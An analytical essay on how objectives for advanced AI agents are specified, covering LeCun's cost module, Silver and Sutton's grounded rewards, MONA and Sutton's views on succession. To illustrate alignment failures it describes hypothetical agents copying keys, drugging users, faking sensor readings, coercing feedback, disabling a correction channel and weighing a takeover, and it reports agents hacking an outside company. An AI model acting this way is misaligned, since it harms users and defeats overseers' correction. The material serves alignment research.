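| People | Their company; interacting with them; their praise; their joy | Their pain |
| Work and safety | Fulfilling a particular program | Wielding dangerous tools |

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary for general readers, adds the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". The two passages in the paper contain fewer than 250 words of suggestions, and LeCun gives no formula for any of the drives. Some hardly need one, because a battery gauge already measures the energy supply and a force sensor detects collisions. But a drive toward human joy needs something that can recognize joy, which no sensor measures.

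LeCun prefers to write an objective and let the agent work out the behavior, rather than program each behavior explicitly, train the agent to copy an expert, or have it infer an objective from what experts do. He prefers this because a preset behavior fails when conditions change, while an agent with an objective can adapt. He also considers it much simpler than explicit programming, since it "merely requires to design an objective". That is plausible if the objective is for a robot to stand up, but much less obvious if the objective is for it to be kind.

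### Drives that work against control

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, assumes for the sake of argument that the architecture would work. He also shares much of LeCun's view of how such a machine would be organized. But he argues that an agent built on the drives in the table would probably try to escape human control.

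His first examples are hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that dislikes having a low battery, and can foresee that people might not recharge it, has a reason to charm them into recharging it or, better still, to find a way to recharge without permission. An agent that dislikes pain has a reason to control anyone who might cause it. An agent that enjoys novelty has a reason to find its own sources of novelty in case people give it dull work.

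LeCun's agent minimizes intrinsic cost over the long run, so even a small risk can add up. Suppose a flat battery adds 100 to the laboratory robot's intrinsic cost, and staff forget to charge it on one night in a hundred. The expected cost is 1 per night, or 365 over a year. Copying the charging-room key might add a one-time cost of 20 for the effort. If no other part of the cost involves keys, copying the key is the better plan.

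Byrnes argues that removing the three drives may not solve the problem, because the agent may need its curiosity and because instrumental convergence applies just as much to useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell. People have these drives too, and most make decent colleagues if others treat them well, but Byrnes thinks this works only because most people also have drives toward friendship, kindness and following norms. A sociopath, for example, gets hungry like anyone else but doesn't respond to kindness by becoming kind.

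How much this matters depends on the size of the drives and the ability of the agent. A warehouse robot that cannot model its owner's intentions will just drive to the charger. The argument applies to the agent LeCun wants to build, which would understand people and plan over long periods. Its social drives have to outweigh the others, even though they are the ones nobody can measure directly with a sensor.

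### A frozen classifier of human joy

LeCun does not explain how the social drives would work, so Byrnes proposes a method that he says is a guess. Engineers would record early video from the robot and pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether the robot is in their company, whether a human is praising it, and whether a human is in pain. They would combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting negatively, and train a neural network to predict that score for any frame. They would then freeze the network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

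His first counterexample is a ward where the robot has strapped people to beds and put them on heroin drips. They are delirious with pleasure and keep thanking it. With equal weights, the ward gets 10 each for interaction, joy, company and praise, and loses 1 for pain, for a total of 39. A robot helping someone through painful physiotherapy might get 8, 3, 9 and 3 in the same categories and lose 6 for pain, for a total of 17. The network need not make any mistake to produce these scores. The people who rated the frames answered the questions correctly, but the questions left out almost everything that makes the ward appalling.

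A commenter on the essay objected that this shows only that the questions were bad, and that a better score would predict how people today, properly informed and free from manipulation, would judge the future that a plan leads to. Byrnes agrees that LeCun's description is easy to improve on, but claims that nobody has a version good enough to give a strong reason to expect a safe result. Better questions would still leave two problems, because the agent searches for plans that score well on two learned estimates.

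One of these estimates is the score model. It learned from frames that the robot recorded early on, but must score situations unlike any of them. In Byrnes's example, the robot likes watching films of happy people, because a happy face on a screen also gets a high score. It starts making its own films and discovers that distorting the texture in a certain way produces an extremely high score, though no human would see anything joyful in the result. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples*, and have known for over a decade that image classifiers are vulnerable to them.

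The more plans a planner considers, the more likely it is to find one that the score model wrongly rates highly. Suppose the model wrongly gives the top score to one plan in 10,000. A planner that considers 10 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 100,000 has a chance of more than 99.99%. LeCun's actor could be even more likely to find these errors than a random search. A standard way to construct an adversarial example is to calculate how each small change to an input would alter a classifier's output, and then follow the slope. The actor does the same with its plans, using the world model to calculate how each change would alter the score. This restricts it to situations that the world model predicts it can bring about, but a capable agent can bring about a great many.

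The critic, the other learned estimate, predicts intrinsic cost from past experience, but an agent that can invent new technology will consider plans that resemble nothing in its memory. If the critic underestimates the cost of one of these plans, the agent may rank it first. Byrnes points out that the agent would see such a plan as a brilliant unconventional idea, even though people would see it as exploiting an error. Even a perfect intrinsic cost would not prevent this, because it would correct the critic too late.

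Engineers could penalize plans that differ too much from past experience. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but worries that the simplest versions would stop the agent from learning or inventing anything. Engineers could also keep retraining the score model on its mistakes, as they would with any other classifier. LeCun's rule of immutability forbids this with good reason, since an agent able to influence its own score model could make it more lenient. But a frozen model's errors stay in place for as long as the agent keeps searching.

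### A fixed module that reads changing representations

In the comments, a reader suggested that the intrinsic cost module would take as input the world model's representations, which contain concepts such as people and objects, rather than raw video. LeCun's text supports this, because the module's input is the state that perception estimates or the world model predicts. Byrnes accepted that a score model might generalize better from concepts than from pixels, but he didn't see why the problem would disappear.

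The change also makes labeling harder, because a representation may reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it. If someone in the scene is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label might depend on whether the agent is thinking about the comfort or the distress, and labelers would have to interpret a neural network to find out.

Byrnes then raised a puzzle that seems deeper. The world model's representations keep changing as it learns, but the module that reads them is supposed to stay fixed. Suppose the 40th number in the representation tracks smiles when the engineers freeze the score model. After another year of learning, smiles might be spread over a dozen other numbers, and the 40th might track the brightness of the room. The drive toward joy would have become a drive toward bright rooms, even though no one had changed the intrinsic cost module.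 This is a harder version of Hibbard's difficulty, because the designer has to describe joy to an agent that keeps revising its concept of joy.

Roman Leventov, another commenter, replied that mutability is a matter of degree. An "immutable" module is one that changes very slowly, when engineers release a new version, and they could slow changes to the world model in the same way. He suggested that its high-level concepts might stay nearly constant for five years at a time, so that the critic, the safety checks and people's understanding could keep up. That would probably solve the puzzle, but it would sacrifice much of the architecture's main attraction, an agent that keeps learning about the world. Leventov also suggested separate networks to translate representations into readable text. If engineers kept these translators up to date as well, they would help people notice that the 40th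 number had changed its meaning.

### Proposed repairs

Leventov expanded his replies into *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), whose title refers to LeCun's stack of JEPAs. One of its proposals is an "Altruism Controller", which would keep statistics on how much social and self-interested drives contribute to the agent's plans in each kind of situation. Saving energy can reasonably dominate when a robot opens a cupboard, but people's welfare should dominate when it plans a whole day among them. If self-interested drives contributed unusually strongly to a plan for the day, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure the actor.

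Like a fraud alert on a bank account, the controller could catch a robot that suddenly devoted its day to obtaining keys. But it depends on the social terms measuring the right thing. The heroin ward plan scores extremely well on human joy, so the controller would classify it as altruistic. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it.

He also proposed adding parts to the critic to judge whether a plan meets the standards of reasoning that people expect in ethics, science, psychology and other disciplines. He said this would be much harder to do than to propose, partly because people disagree about those standards. Byrnes replied that disagreement was not the main obstacle, because he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted.

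Peter McCluskey, a commenter, suggested starting from a network that had learned a lot about how people feel by predicting video and text. Byrnes thought this was a good way to train the score model and already compatible with his reconstruction. Such a network would supply better knowledge of human feelings, but the agent would still search for whatever the final score rewarded.

Freezing the module does not stop the agent from controlling its inputs either, as another commenter observed. People avoid guilt by arranging not to hear about the harm they cause, and a robot whose cost rises when it sees human pain could lower that cost by staying out of rooms where people are suffering. A world model that kept track of those rooms would reduce this incentive only if the cost applied to suffering the agent infers as well as suffering it sees. LeCun's description does not specify whether it would.

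### Guardrails and LeCun's defense

LeCun handles safety through the cost module. The 2022 paper refers in passing to cost terms that act as "safety guardrails", and in later talks he has called them *guardrail objectives*, which the agent has to satisfy along with its task. For example, a guardrail might add 50 to the cost of any state in which a robot's arm moves fast within a meter of a person. The planner would predict such a state, compute the higher total cost, and slow the arm before the violation occurred.

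LeCun made the case for this at an industrial AI event in Seoul on October 12, 2026. He argued that nobody can ensure a system will act safely unless it can predict the consequences of its own actions, and that language models do not reliably understand those consequences (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). A Chinese account of the event, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), adds that he thinks it is hard to constrain a language model completely by fine-tuning alone, because users find prompts that get around its training. A system driven by objectives could check safety constraints before each action. He admitted that building one would not be simple, but considers it an engineering problem.

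This is an advantage because a guardrail in the cost module has a known location and formula, and engineers can log every occasion on which it affected a plan. But the guardrail is only as reliable as the predictions it scores. A hard-wired term can directly score only the states within the planning horizon, and beyond that the agent relies on the critic's learned estimate. The guardrail also doesn't check actions in Mode-1, where the policy acts without using the cost. A policy trained to imitate plans made with the guardrail will usually avoid what it penalizes, but this is the same kind of assurance that fine-tuning gives for a language model.

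Because the guardrail is one term in a weighted sum, a penalty of 50 stops the arm only if rushing lowers the other terms by less than 50. Engineers could make the guardrail absolute and reject any plan that breaks it, but in an uncertain world nearly every plan has some chance of doing so, and they would have to decide how much risk to accept. Guardrails suit hazards such as force, speed and temperature well because sensors can measure them, and industry has long experience of setting such limits. A guardrail against manipulating people would need a learned classifier, which would have the same problems as the score model.

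LeCun's broader defense is that engineers will find and fix such flaws as they go. 박 (2026), in the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, writes that he called an AI takeover science fiction and argued that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, so that no superhuman system would suddenly appear and take control. The 2022 paper fits this view, since it is a sketch that also leaves the memory and the configurator vague, and LeCun expected the work to take many years.

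The comparison with jets is fair for most mistakes a robot can make. If it breaks a flask, engineers can easily see the fault and change a weight the same afternoon. The comparison is weaker for an agent that has a reason to hide its faults or resist correction, and Byrnes expects these drives to produce such an agent. He therefore objects to treating the intrinsic cost as one unfinished detail among many, and argues that other work on the design should stop until someone has solved it.

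LeCun had expressed his confidence more bluntly a few days before Seoul, in an interview with Forlini (2026) published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. AI agents had recently broken into outside systems, including in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called these incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

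If LeCun is right about the agents, the incidents were cases of specification gaming, and his own cost module is also vulnerable to it. A better sandbox would no doubt have helped, as a second line of defense. Sandboxes are less useful for a household robot, or any other agent that has to work out in the world.

### What planners built since then minimize

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, a company based in Paris. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes its business as building world models for industry, and Nam reports that these models use the JEPA approach.

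The best-known test of that approach in a robot came from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video and then trained a predictor of the effects of actions on about 62 hours of robot recordings. They used the result to control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The planning loop is close to LeCun's Mode-2, but the cost is much simpler. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, the encoder turns it into a representation z*, and the planner looks for actions that minimize

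cost = |ẑ − z*|

where ẑ is the representation that the model predicts the actions will lead to, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

For longer jobs, such as picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else, the experimenters supplied a series of photographs showing the gripper holding the cup, then the cup near its destination, then the cup in place. LeCun's paper assigns the choice of subgoals to the configurator, but in these experiments people chose both the subgoals and the final goal.

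A goal photograph avoids some of the trouble with a list of drives. The arm has no hunger or curiosity to satisfy, and it has nothing further to gain once it reaches the goal. The photograph also covers some things that nobody thought to mention, because a beaker knocked over in view of the camera makes the scene look less like the picture. But it doesn't cover anything outside the frame, or anything that happens on the way and leaves no trace at the end. An aim such as keeping a patient comfortable for a month is also hard to photograph.

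Later work with LeCun as a co-author has improved the planning and kept this kind of objective. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) compares ways of building and training such planners, again using the distance to a goal's representation as the cost. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou et al., 2026) trains the representations to make this distance reflect how hard it is to get from one state to another. For example, a cup behind a wall would count as far away even if it looked close. The distance then serves part of the critic's function, but the goal still comes from outside the system.

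None of these three planners has an intrinsic cost module, and in Seoul LeCun still described checking constraints before acting as something future systems would do. Industrial customers may not need the module much, since a factory can supply a goal for each job. The agent in the 2022 paper would have to act for long periods without anyone giving it a photograph of the goal, so someone would have to write its drives.

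## Rewards from measurements of the world, as Silver and Sutton propose

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is the author of the reward hypothesis. They propose that an agent's reward should come from measurable quantities in the world, such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or a company's profit, and they call such rewards *grounded*. If the proposal worked, engineers would not have to write a formula for each drive, as in LeCun's design, and nobody would have to send a score in every cycle, as Hutter imagined for AIXI.

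### What "Reward is Enough" leaves open

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton conjectured that maximizing a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that researchers usually study separately. A simple goal may require many skills if the world is complicated enough. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel must recognize nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its food and watch other squirrels.

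They also considered an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To become very good at this, it might have to tell pebbles apart, find beaches, understand the tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a company that collects pebbles. They meant the example to show that intelligence could emerge from almost any reward. If so, the agent's intelligence is no evidence that its reward was a good one, as the orthogonality thesis implies. The pebble collector would have no reason to be honest with the people it persuaded unless honesty brought in more pebbles.

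The conjecture remains hard to test, because the clearest successes of reinforcement learning came in games, where the rules define winning exactly. Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, pointed out that Silver, Sutton and their co-authors had not considered the ability to design reinforcement-learning agents. If people can do this, an AGI should be able to as well, so he asked whether some environment would reward an agent for doing it. Designing an agent includes choosing its reward, and an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would presumably give the agents it built the same reward.

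### The Alberta Plan and OaK

Sutton's research program takes the reward as given. The *Alberta Plan*, which he published with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski in 2022, lists twelve steps toward an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. The agent has a perception module, policies, value functions and a world model, and it receives the reward as a special number among its inputs. The steps cover learning features, prediction, control, planning and abstraction, but none covers choosing the reward.

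One of the last steps is an architecture called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, which Sutton has since presented as a route to superintelligence. An *option*, such as "go to the elevator", is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. An OaK agent picks out features of its experience that seem important and makes reaching each one a subproblem. For each subproblem, it learns an option that solves it and a model of where that option leads. It plans with these models instead of with single movements.

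The agent therefore sets many of its own subgoals, but the original reward still counts while it pursues them, so what that reward includes or omits affects how the agent reaches them. Suppose the laboratory robot gives itself a bonus of 20 for reaching the elevator, and its original reward is −1 per minute and −10 per broken flask. A shortcut takes 1 minute and breaks a flask, for a score of 20 − 1 − 10 = 9. The long way takes 3 minutes and breaks nothing, for a score of 17, so the robot learns to go the long way. If the engineer had forgotten to include breakages, the shortcut would have scored 19, and the robot would have learned to take it.

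When Patel asked Sutton about the reward in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called it arbitrary. He said that in chess it is winning, for a squirrel it might be nuts, and for animals in general it has to do with pleasure and pain. He thought it should probably also include something for understanding the environment better. Treating the reward as arbitrary is sensible for someone who wants a theory of learning that works for any goal, but it leaves the choice of goal to whoever builds the agent.

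### Measurements in place of judgments

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI is moving from learning mostly from human data to learning mostly from what agents experience over months or years. They say the reward has to change too, because human experts usually judge an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton call this *prejudgement* and think it limits what the agent can learn.

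For example, suppose an assistant suggests a cake recipe with an odd ingredient. If a pastry chef reads the recipe and scores it 3 out of 10, training will discourage such recipes. If people bake and eat the cake and score it 9, training will encourage such recipes. Both scores come from people, but only the second measures a consequence of the agent's action. Grounded rewards can therefore include human reports, such as how tired someone feels after exercise or how bad a headache is.

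The paper lists 23 kinds of quantity that a reward could be based on, including profit, sales, exam results, crop yields, likes, hunger, pain, energy consumption and climate metrics. An agent looking for stronger materials could get its reward from tensile strength in a simulator, and one meant to reduce global warming could get it from measured levels of carbon dioxide.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence that grounding can take an agent beyond its human examples comes from AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated another hundred million by working with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker is close to an ideal source of reward because it measures almost exactly what the mathematician wants.

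A reward based on carbon dioxide levels is much further from the ideal. An agent could lower the level by shutting down farms and power stations or, if the reward depended on a few sensors, by scrubbing the air around them. A grounded reward depends on something that happened, which may not be what people wanted. The list of 23 quantities includes several, such as likes and profit, that people already complain about companies maximizing.

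### A reward that adapts to the user

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent with a single fixed reward signal would not be the general-purpose assistant people want, because users have different goals and change them. They therefore sketch a reward function that is a neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and if a user asks to learn Spanish, it might return exam results.

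The user can then say how satisfied they are, and the system uses this feedback to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe the arrangement as *bi-level optimization*, meaning that one optimization runs inside another. In symbols, it might look like this:

Lower level: π(θ) = the policy π that maximizes the expected sum of γᵗ · R(xₜ; θ)

Upper level: θ* = the settings θ that maximize the expected value of F(π(θ))

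Here xₜ stands for the measurements at time t, θ for the adjustable settings of the reward network R, and F for the user's feedback on the agent's behavior. Most of the learning happens at the lower level, from measurements that arrive constantly. The upper level needs only occasional feedback, so a little human data could direct a lot of learning.

Under this proposal, engineers design the network and decide which measurements it can read, the user states a goal and reacts to the results, and the system works out the formula for the objective. The system can keep changing that formula while the agent is in use, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost has to stay fixed.

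### The fitness example with numbers

Suppose the reward for improving someone's fitness is a weighted sum of three daily readings:

R = a · (fall in resting heart rate) + b · (hours of sleep) + c · (thousands of steps)

The network starts with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1. The agent is choosing between hard and moderate training. The table also includes a third plan, which combines two of Byrnes's examples from *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In this plan, the agent drugs the user to make them sleep and attaches their step tracker to a paint shaker. All the numbers are made up.

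| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Sleep | Steps (thousands) | First reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 4 | 6 | 20 | 34 | 30 |
| Moderate training | 3 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 31.8 |
| Sedative and shaker | 5 | 11 | 60 | **81** | **55** |

If the agent can only send workout suggestions, the third plan is unavailable and the scheme works well. The agent begins with hard training, which scores 34 against 23 for moderate training. After two weeks the user reports being exhausted, and the network changes the weights to a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0.2. Moderate training now scores 31.8 against 30 for hard training, so the agent switches and the user is happier, without anyone having to know the right weights in advance.

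If the agent can carry out the third plan, that plan scores highest both before and after the adjustment. It would do so under any set of positive weights, because it has the highest reading in all three columns. However often the user complains, the network won't find positive weights that favor real exercise.

A network can use more complicated formulas than a weighted sum. For example, it could stop counting sleep beyond 8 hours, steps beyond 10,000 and any fall in heart rate beyond 4. These caps would remove the incentive for extreme readings, which matters because a reward for a low heart rate alone would be highest if the user's heart stopped. But under the adjusted weights, the sedative and shaker would still score 8 + 24 + 2 = 34, which beats moderate training at 31.8. The caps don't prevent this because a shaker can produce 10,000 steps as easily as 60,000.

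### Silver's reply about paperclips

The standard example of a badly chosen reward is a machine that maximizes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton reply that their reward function could change as soon as people showed concern, long before the resources ran out. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system or neglects long-term well-being. Silver made the same argument on DeepMind's podcast, describing a system that aimed to support human well-being and understood people's signals of happiness and distress. He said that if its paperclips began to distress people, the system would choose a different combination of measurements.

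Neither Silver nor Sutton presents this as a finished solution. They write that, as with goals people set for each other, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that longer periods of autonomous action give people fewer chances to step in. On the podcast, Silver said that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research. They suggest two other reasons for optimism. An agent that learns from experience can adapt when a pandemic or a broken machine changes its circumstances, while a fixed program may carry on as before. Experiments in the physical world, such as drug trials, also take time, which may slow down AI self-improvement.

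The reply is convincing for harms that people notice while they can still do something about them. A factory that makes too many paperclips annoys its neighbors, fills its warehouse and loses money, any of which could lead to a correction. The reply is less convincing if the agent can affect the signals of human concern, and Byrnes focuses his criticism on this case.

### Forced feedback

Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one can also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and the measurements as a means of increasing it. Suppose the user gives a satisfaction score from 0 to 10, and each point adds 10 to the adjusted reward in the fitness example. If the user gives moderate training an 8, its reward is 31.8 + 80 = 111.8. A drugged user who complains gives a 0, so the reward for the sedative and shaker is only 55. Moderate training now has the higher reward,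 which solves the problem that no choice of weights could solve.

But the agent could threaten the user until they gave it a 10, and this version of the plan would be worth 55 + 100 = 155. Byrnes makes this point about every signal of human approval that Silver mentions. The agent can gain by forcing people to give good feedback if its reward depends on feedback, or by changing people so that they show more signs of happiness if it depends on those.

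Byrnes is less sure how to interpret the two-level version. He imagines two big buttons on the wall, marked "good" and "bad", which train a small learning system inside the reward function. The small system chooses weights for perhaps 100 measurements, including the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of likes on Facebook. Byrnes calls the set of possible combinations a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help if every one would make a powerful agent dangerous.

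The fitness example shows that this can happen, since the sedative plan beats real exercise under every positive weighting. It doesn't show that this must happen, because a richer set of measurements might include, for example, a blood test for sedatives, and a large negative weight on that test would change the ranking. Byrnes would reply that the agent could then look for a drug that the test misses. His claim that every combination is bad is a prediction about very capable agents, which he supports by finding a flaw in each proposed reward. That is good evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that no combination would work.

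Adjusting the reward can also give the agent an incentive to prevent the adjustment. Suppose the agent judges the future by its present weights and is getting 55 a day from the sedative and shaker. If the user complains after 7 days, the engineers will make it go back to moderate training, which it values at 31.8 a day. Over 100 days, it expects 7 × 55 + 93 × 31.8, or about 3,342, if the complaint gets through, and 5,500 if it blocks the complaint. The agent therefore has a reason to disable the feedback channel, just as the laboratory robot had a reason to disable its stop button.

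An agent that cared about whatever reward it would actually receive, under whichever weights applied at the time, wouldn't mind a change of weights as such, but it would have a reason to steer the user toward weights that are easy to satisfy. In the fitness example, it might encourage the user to care more about steps, because the shaker can supply any number of them. Armstrong found the same incentive in agents that learn their values. Silver and Sutton do not specify which kind of agent they have in mind, and the difference would matter a good deal to anyone who tried to build one.

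In another example from Byrnes, an agent has five years to raise its score on a Spanish exam. It might copy itself, have the copies earn or steal money around the world, and keep the money in case it became useful, perhaps to pay for tutors, research into teaching Spanish, or a bribe to the examiner. The exam is a good measure of Spanish for an ordinary student, who can't do most of these things. A measurement that works for people may rely on limits that a more capable agent doesn't have.

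### Rewarding results with a button

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that specification gaming might make an agent less capable as well as less safe. If developers reward a machine for writing scientific papers that look good, it may learn to write ones that look good but are wrong, and nobody will pay for such a machine. If so, developers would have to solve much of the problem of specification gaming to build anything very capable.

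Byrnes thinks an easy way around this in the short term is to give a person a reward button and tell them to wait. They might ask an agent to earn a billion dollars, and press the button only after the money is in the bank and they have checked that the agent obtained it properly. People can often recognize success without understanding how to achieve it. Someone who knows nothing about making umbrellas can still tell whether one keeps them dry. The button gives the agent very few rewards to learn from, but Byrnes expects that any AGI could learn from rare rewards.

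In Silver and Sutton's terms, the button is a grounded reward from a human, like the verdict of someone who has eaten the cake. It is probably the best version of their idea, because a person who waits for the result can consider anything they notice, including things nobody thought to measure. The commenter objected that putting a person in the loop would sacrifice most of the value of automation. This seems true of a task that needs approval every few minutes, but much less true of a year-long task that needs one press at the end.

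Byrnes compares the method to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then making them work for the next one. He thinks it would produce useful work as long as the agent could not get control of the reward button or the person who presses it. He doubts that it would work for research on AI alignment, because the agent would learn to produce arguments that made someone press the button, and a wrong argument in that field can convince people for years.

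### Plans that people cannot follow

Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that human experts would not have thought of or approved. AlphaZero found such strategies in chess and Go, and changed how people play both games. Silver and Sutton hope for something similar in medicine and materials science, including plans whose early steps look useless or even harmful but pay off much later.

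Other researchers at DeepMind have treated such plans as a hazard. In early 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a training method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action at step t by its immediate reward, rₜ, and the discounted rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's present opinion of the action:

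rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is how much the overseer approves of the action, given where they expect it to lead. The agent can still do things that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

Suppose the fitness agent asks the user to hand over the tracker, supposedly to recalibrate it, and attaches it to the paint shaker the next day. Under ordinary training, the high step count on the second day also reinforces the request on the first. Under MONA, the request is reinforced only by its immediate reward, which is zero, and the approval of an overseer who sees no good reason for it. The agent therefore doesn't learn to make the request to raise the step count.

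In one of the MONA experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model when the program passed, and it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it did not learn this, because the program's success no longer affected how the model was trained to write tests. The method doesn't prevent an agent from gaming the reward in a single step, so the immediate reward still has to be good.

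Using MONA means giving up the kind of discovery that Silver and Sutton want most. If AlphaZero had trained on grandmasters' approval of each move, it would have had trouble learning a move that grandmasters considered a mistake. MONA in effect deliberately brings back prejudgement. Byrnes notes that the two groups at DeepMind describe effective but incomprehensible strategies in strikingly similar language, one as a goal and the other as a danger. He considers MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that AGI will probably need long-term goals, though he wishes it didn't.

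One possible compromise is to let agents pursue long plans freely inside a simulator or proof checker, but require approval for each step that affects people. AlphaProof could safely find proofs by routes no mathematician would have chosen, because the checker guaranteed the result and the search could not hurt anyone. A fitness agent that works with a user for years has no checker to guarantee its results, and its actions could hurt the user.

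### Sutton on control and succession

Byrnes and Sutton exchanged replies on X in April 2025. Sutton's talks suggest that their disagreement extends beyond reward functions to how far people should try to determine what future AI systems aim for.

At a public discussion in 2023, Sutton argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he has since compared calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals to attempts to control what people say and whom they trade with. He thinks fear drives both. His alternative is "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together because each benefits. He admitted that humans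 are often bad at this.

Sutton also expects AI to succeed humanity in some sense. In the interview with Patel, he reasoned that no single authority decides how the world is run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. In his view, the successors could be machines or augmented people. In *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that fear of AI was exaggerated and that some of the organizations and people stoking the fear benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

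Byrnes replies with the example of the European settlement of the Americas, where Europeans could have gained from trading peacefully with Native Americans but often gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land. Cooperation between parties with different goals depends on what each could get by other means. Suppose trade is worth 10 to an AI system, and seizing everything is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If seizure has a 5% chance of success, its expected value is 5, and the system trades. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected value is 20, and the system stops trading and tries to seize everything, even though its goals haven't changed.

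People don't treat their pets or retired parents this way, even when they easily could, because they care about them. Byrnes wants AI systems to care about people in a similar way, and thinks Sutton overlooks this possibility by presenting a choice between building superintelligence as fast as possible and banning it forever under a global dictatorship. Byrnes also rejects the accusation that Sutton hopes for human extinction, as does Sutton himself. He thinks Sutton sees extinction as a bad outcome, but one worth risking to avoid such a ban.

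Sutton's distrust of central control is compatible with wanting a reward function that works. But his case for letting advanced agents have goals of their own is hard to reconcile with his and Silver's aim of a system that users can reliably steer toward whatever they want. If such autonomy is a good outcome, a reward that drifts from the user's wishes is less of a failure. The two-level scheme is designed to correct that drift, on the assumption that it is a failure.

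### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and by September it had hired six people it calls cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Four of them had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of the four, Junhyuk Oh, will lead its reinforcement learning work, as he did for AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

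The company's backers describe its plan in more detail than its system's reward. Huang and Lin, writing for the investment firm Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover everything from its own experience, without pretraining, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs. Index Ventures, in *The Superlearner*, expects the system to rediscover and then surpass human inventions, including language. The British government has invested too. The announcement from its investment program, Sovereign AI (2026), quotes the minister for AI and online safety on the company's promise but doesn't mention what the system's reward will be or how the company will keep the system safe.

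Ineffable confirmed the hires to Kahn and declined to comment further. A new company may have commercial reasons to keep its reward design private, so its silence is weak evidence of how much work it has done. But the question is more pressing for this design than for most. The agents in Silver and Sutton's paper could start from language models, which pick up human habits from the text they learn to predict. A superlearner without pretraining would have no such habits, so any concern it had for people would have to come from its reward and the world in which it trained.

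## Brain-based designs and the brain's own reward function

Some researchers hope to build general intelligence by copying the *neocortex*, the wrinkled outer sheet that makes up about 70% of the human brain and that people rely on to see, speak and plan. The brain also has a reward function, since pain feels bad and food tastes good to a hungry animal. Most of that function seems to lie in older structures beneath the neocortex, so an engineer who copied only the neocortex would have a system that can learn but would still need to find an objective for it.

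### Hawkins's map

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the research company Numenta in 2005, starts his theory of the brain from an observation by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that the regions for sight, touch and hearing have remarkably similar wiring. Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex repeats one basic unit, the *cortical column*, and Hawkins estimates that a human has about 150,000 of them. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that each column learns models of whole objects as a small patch of sensor moves across them, much as a person can learn the shape of a mug by running a fingertip over it.

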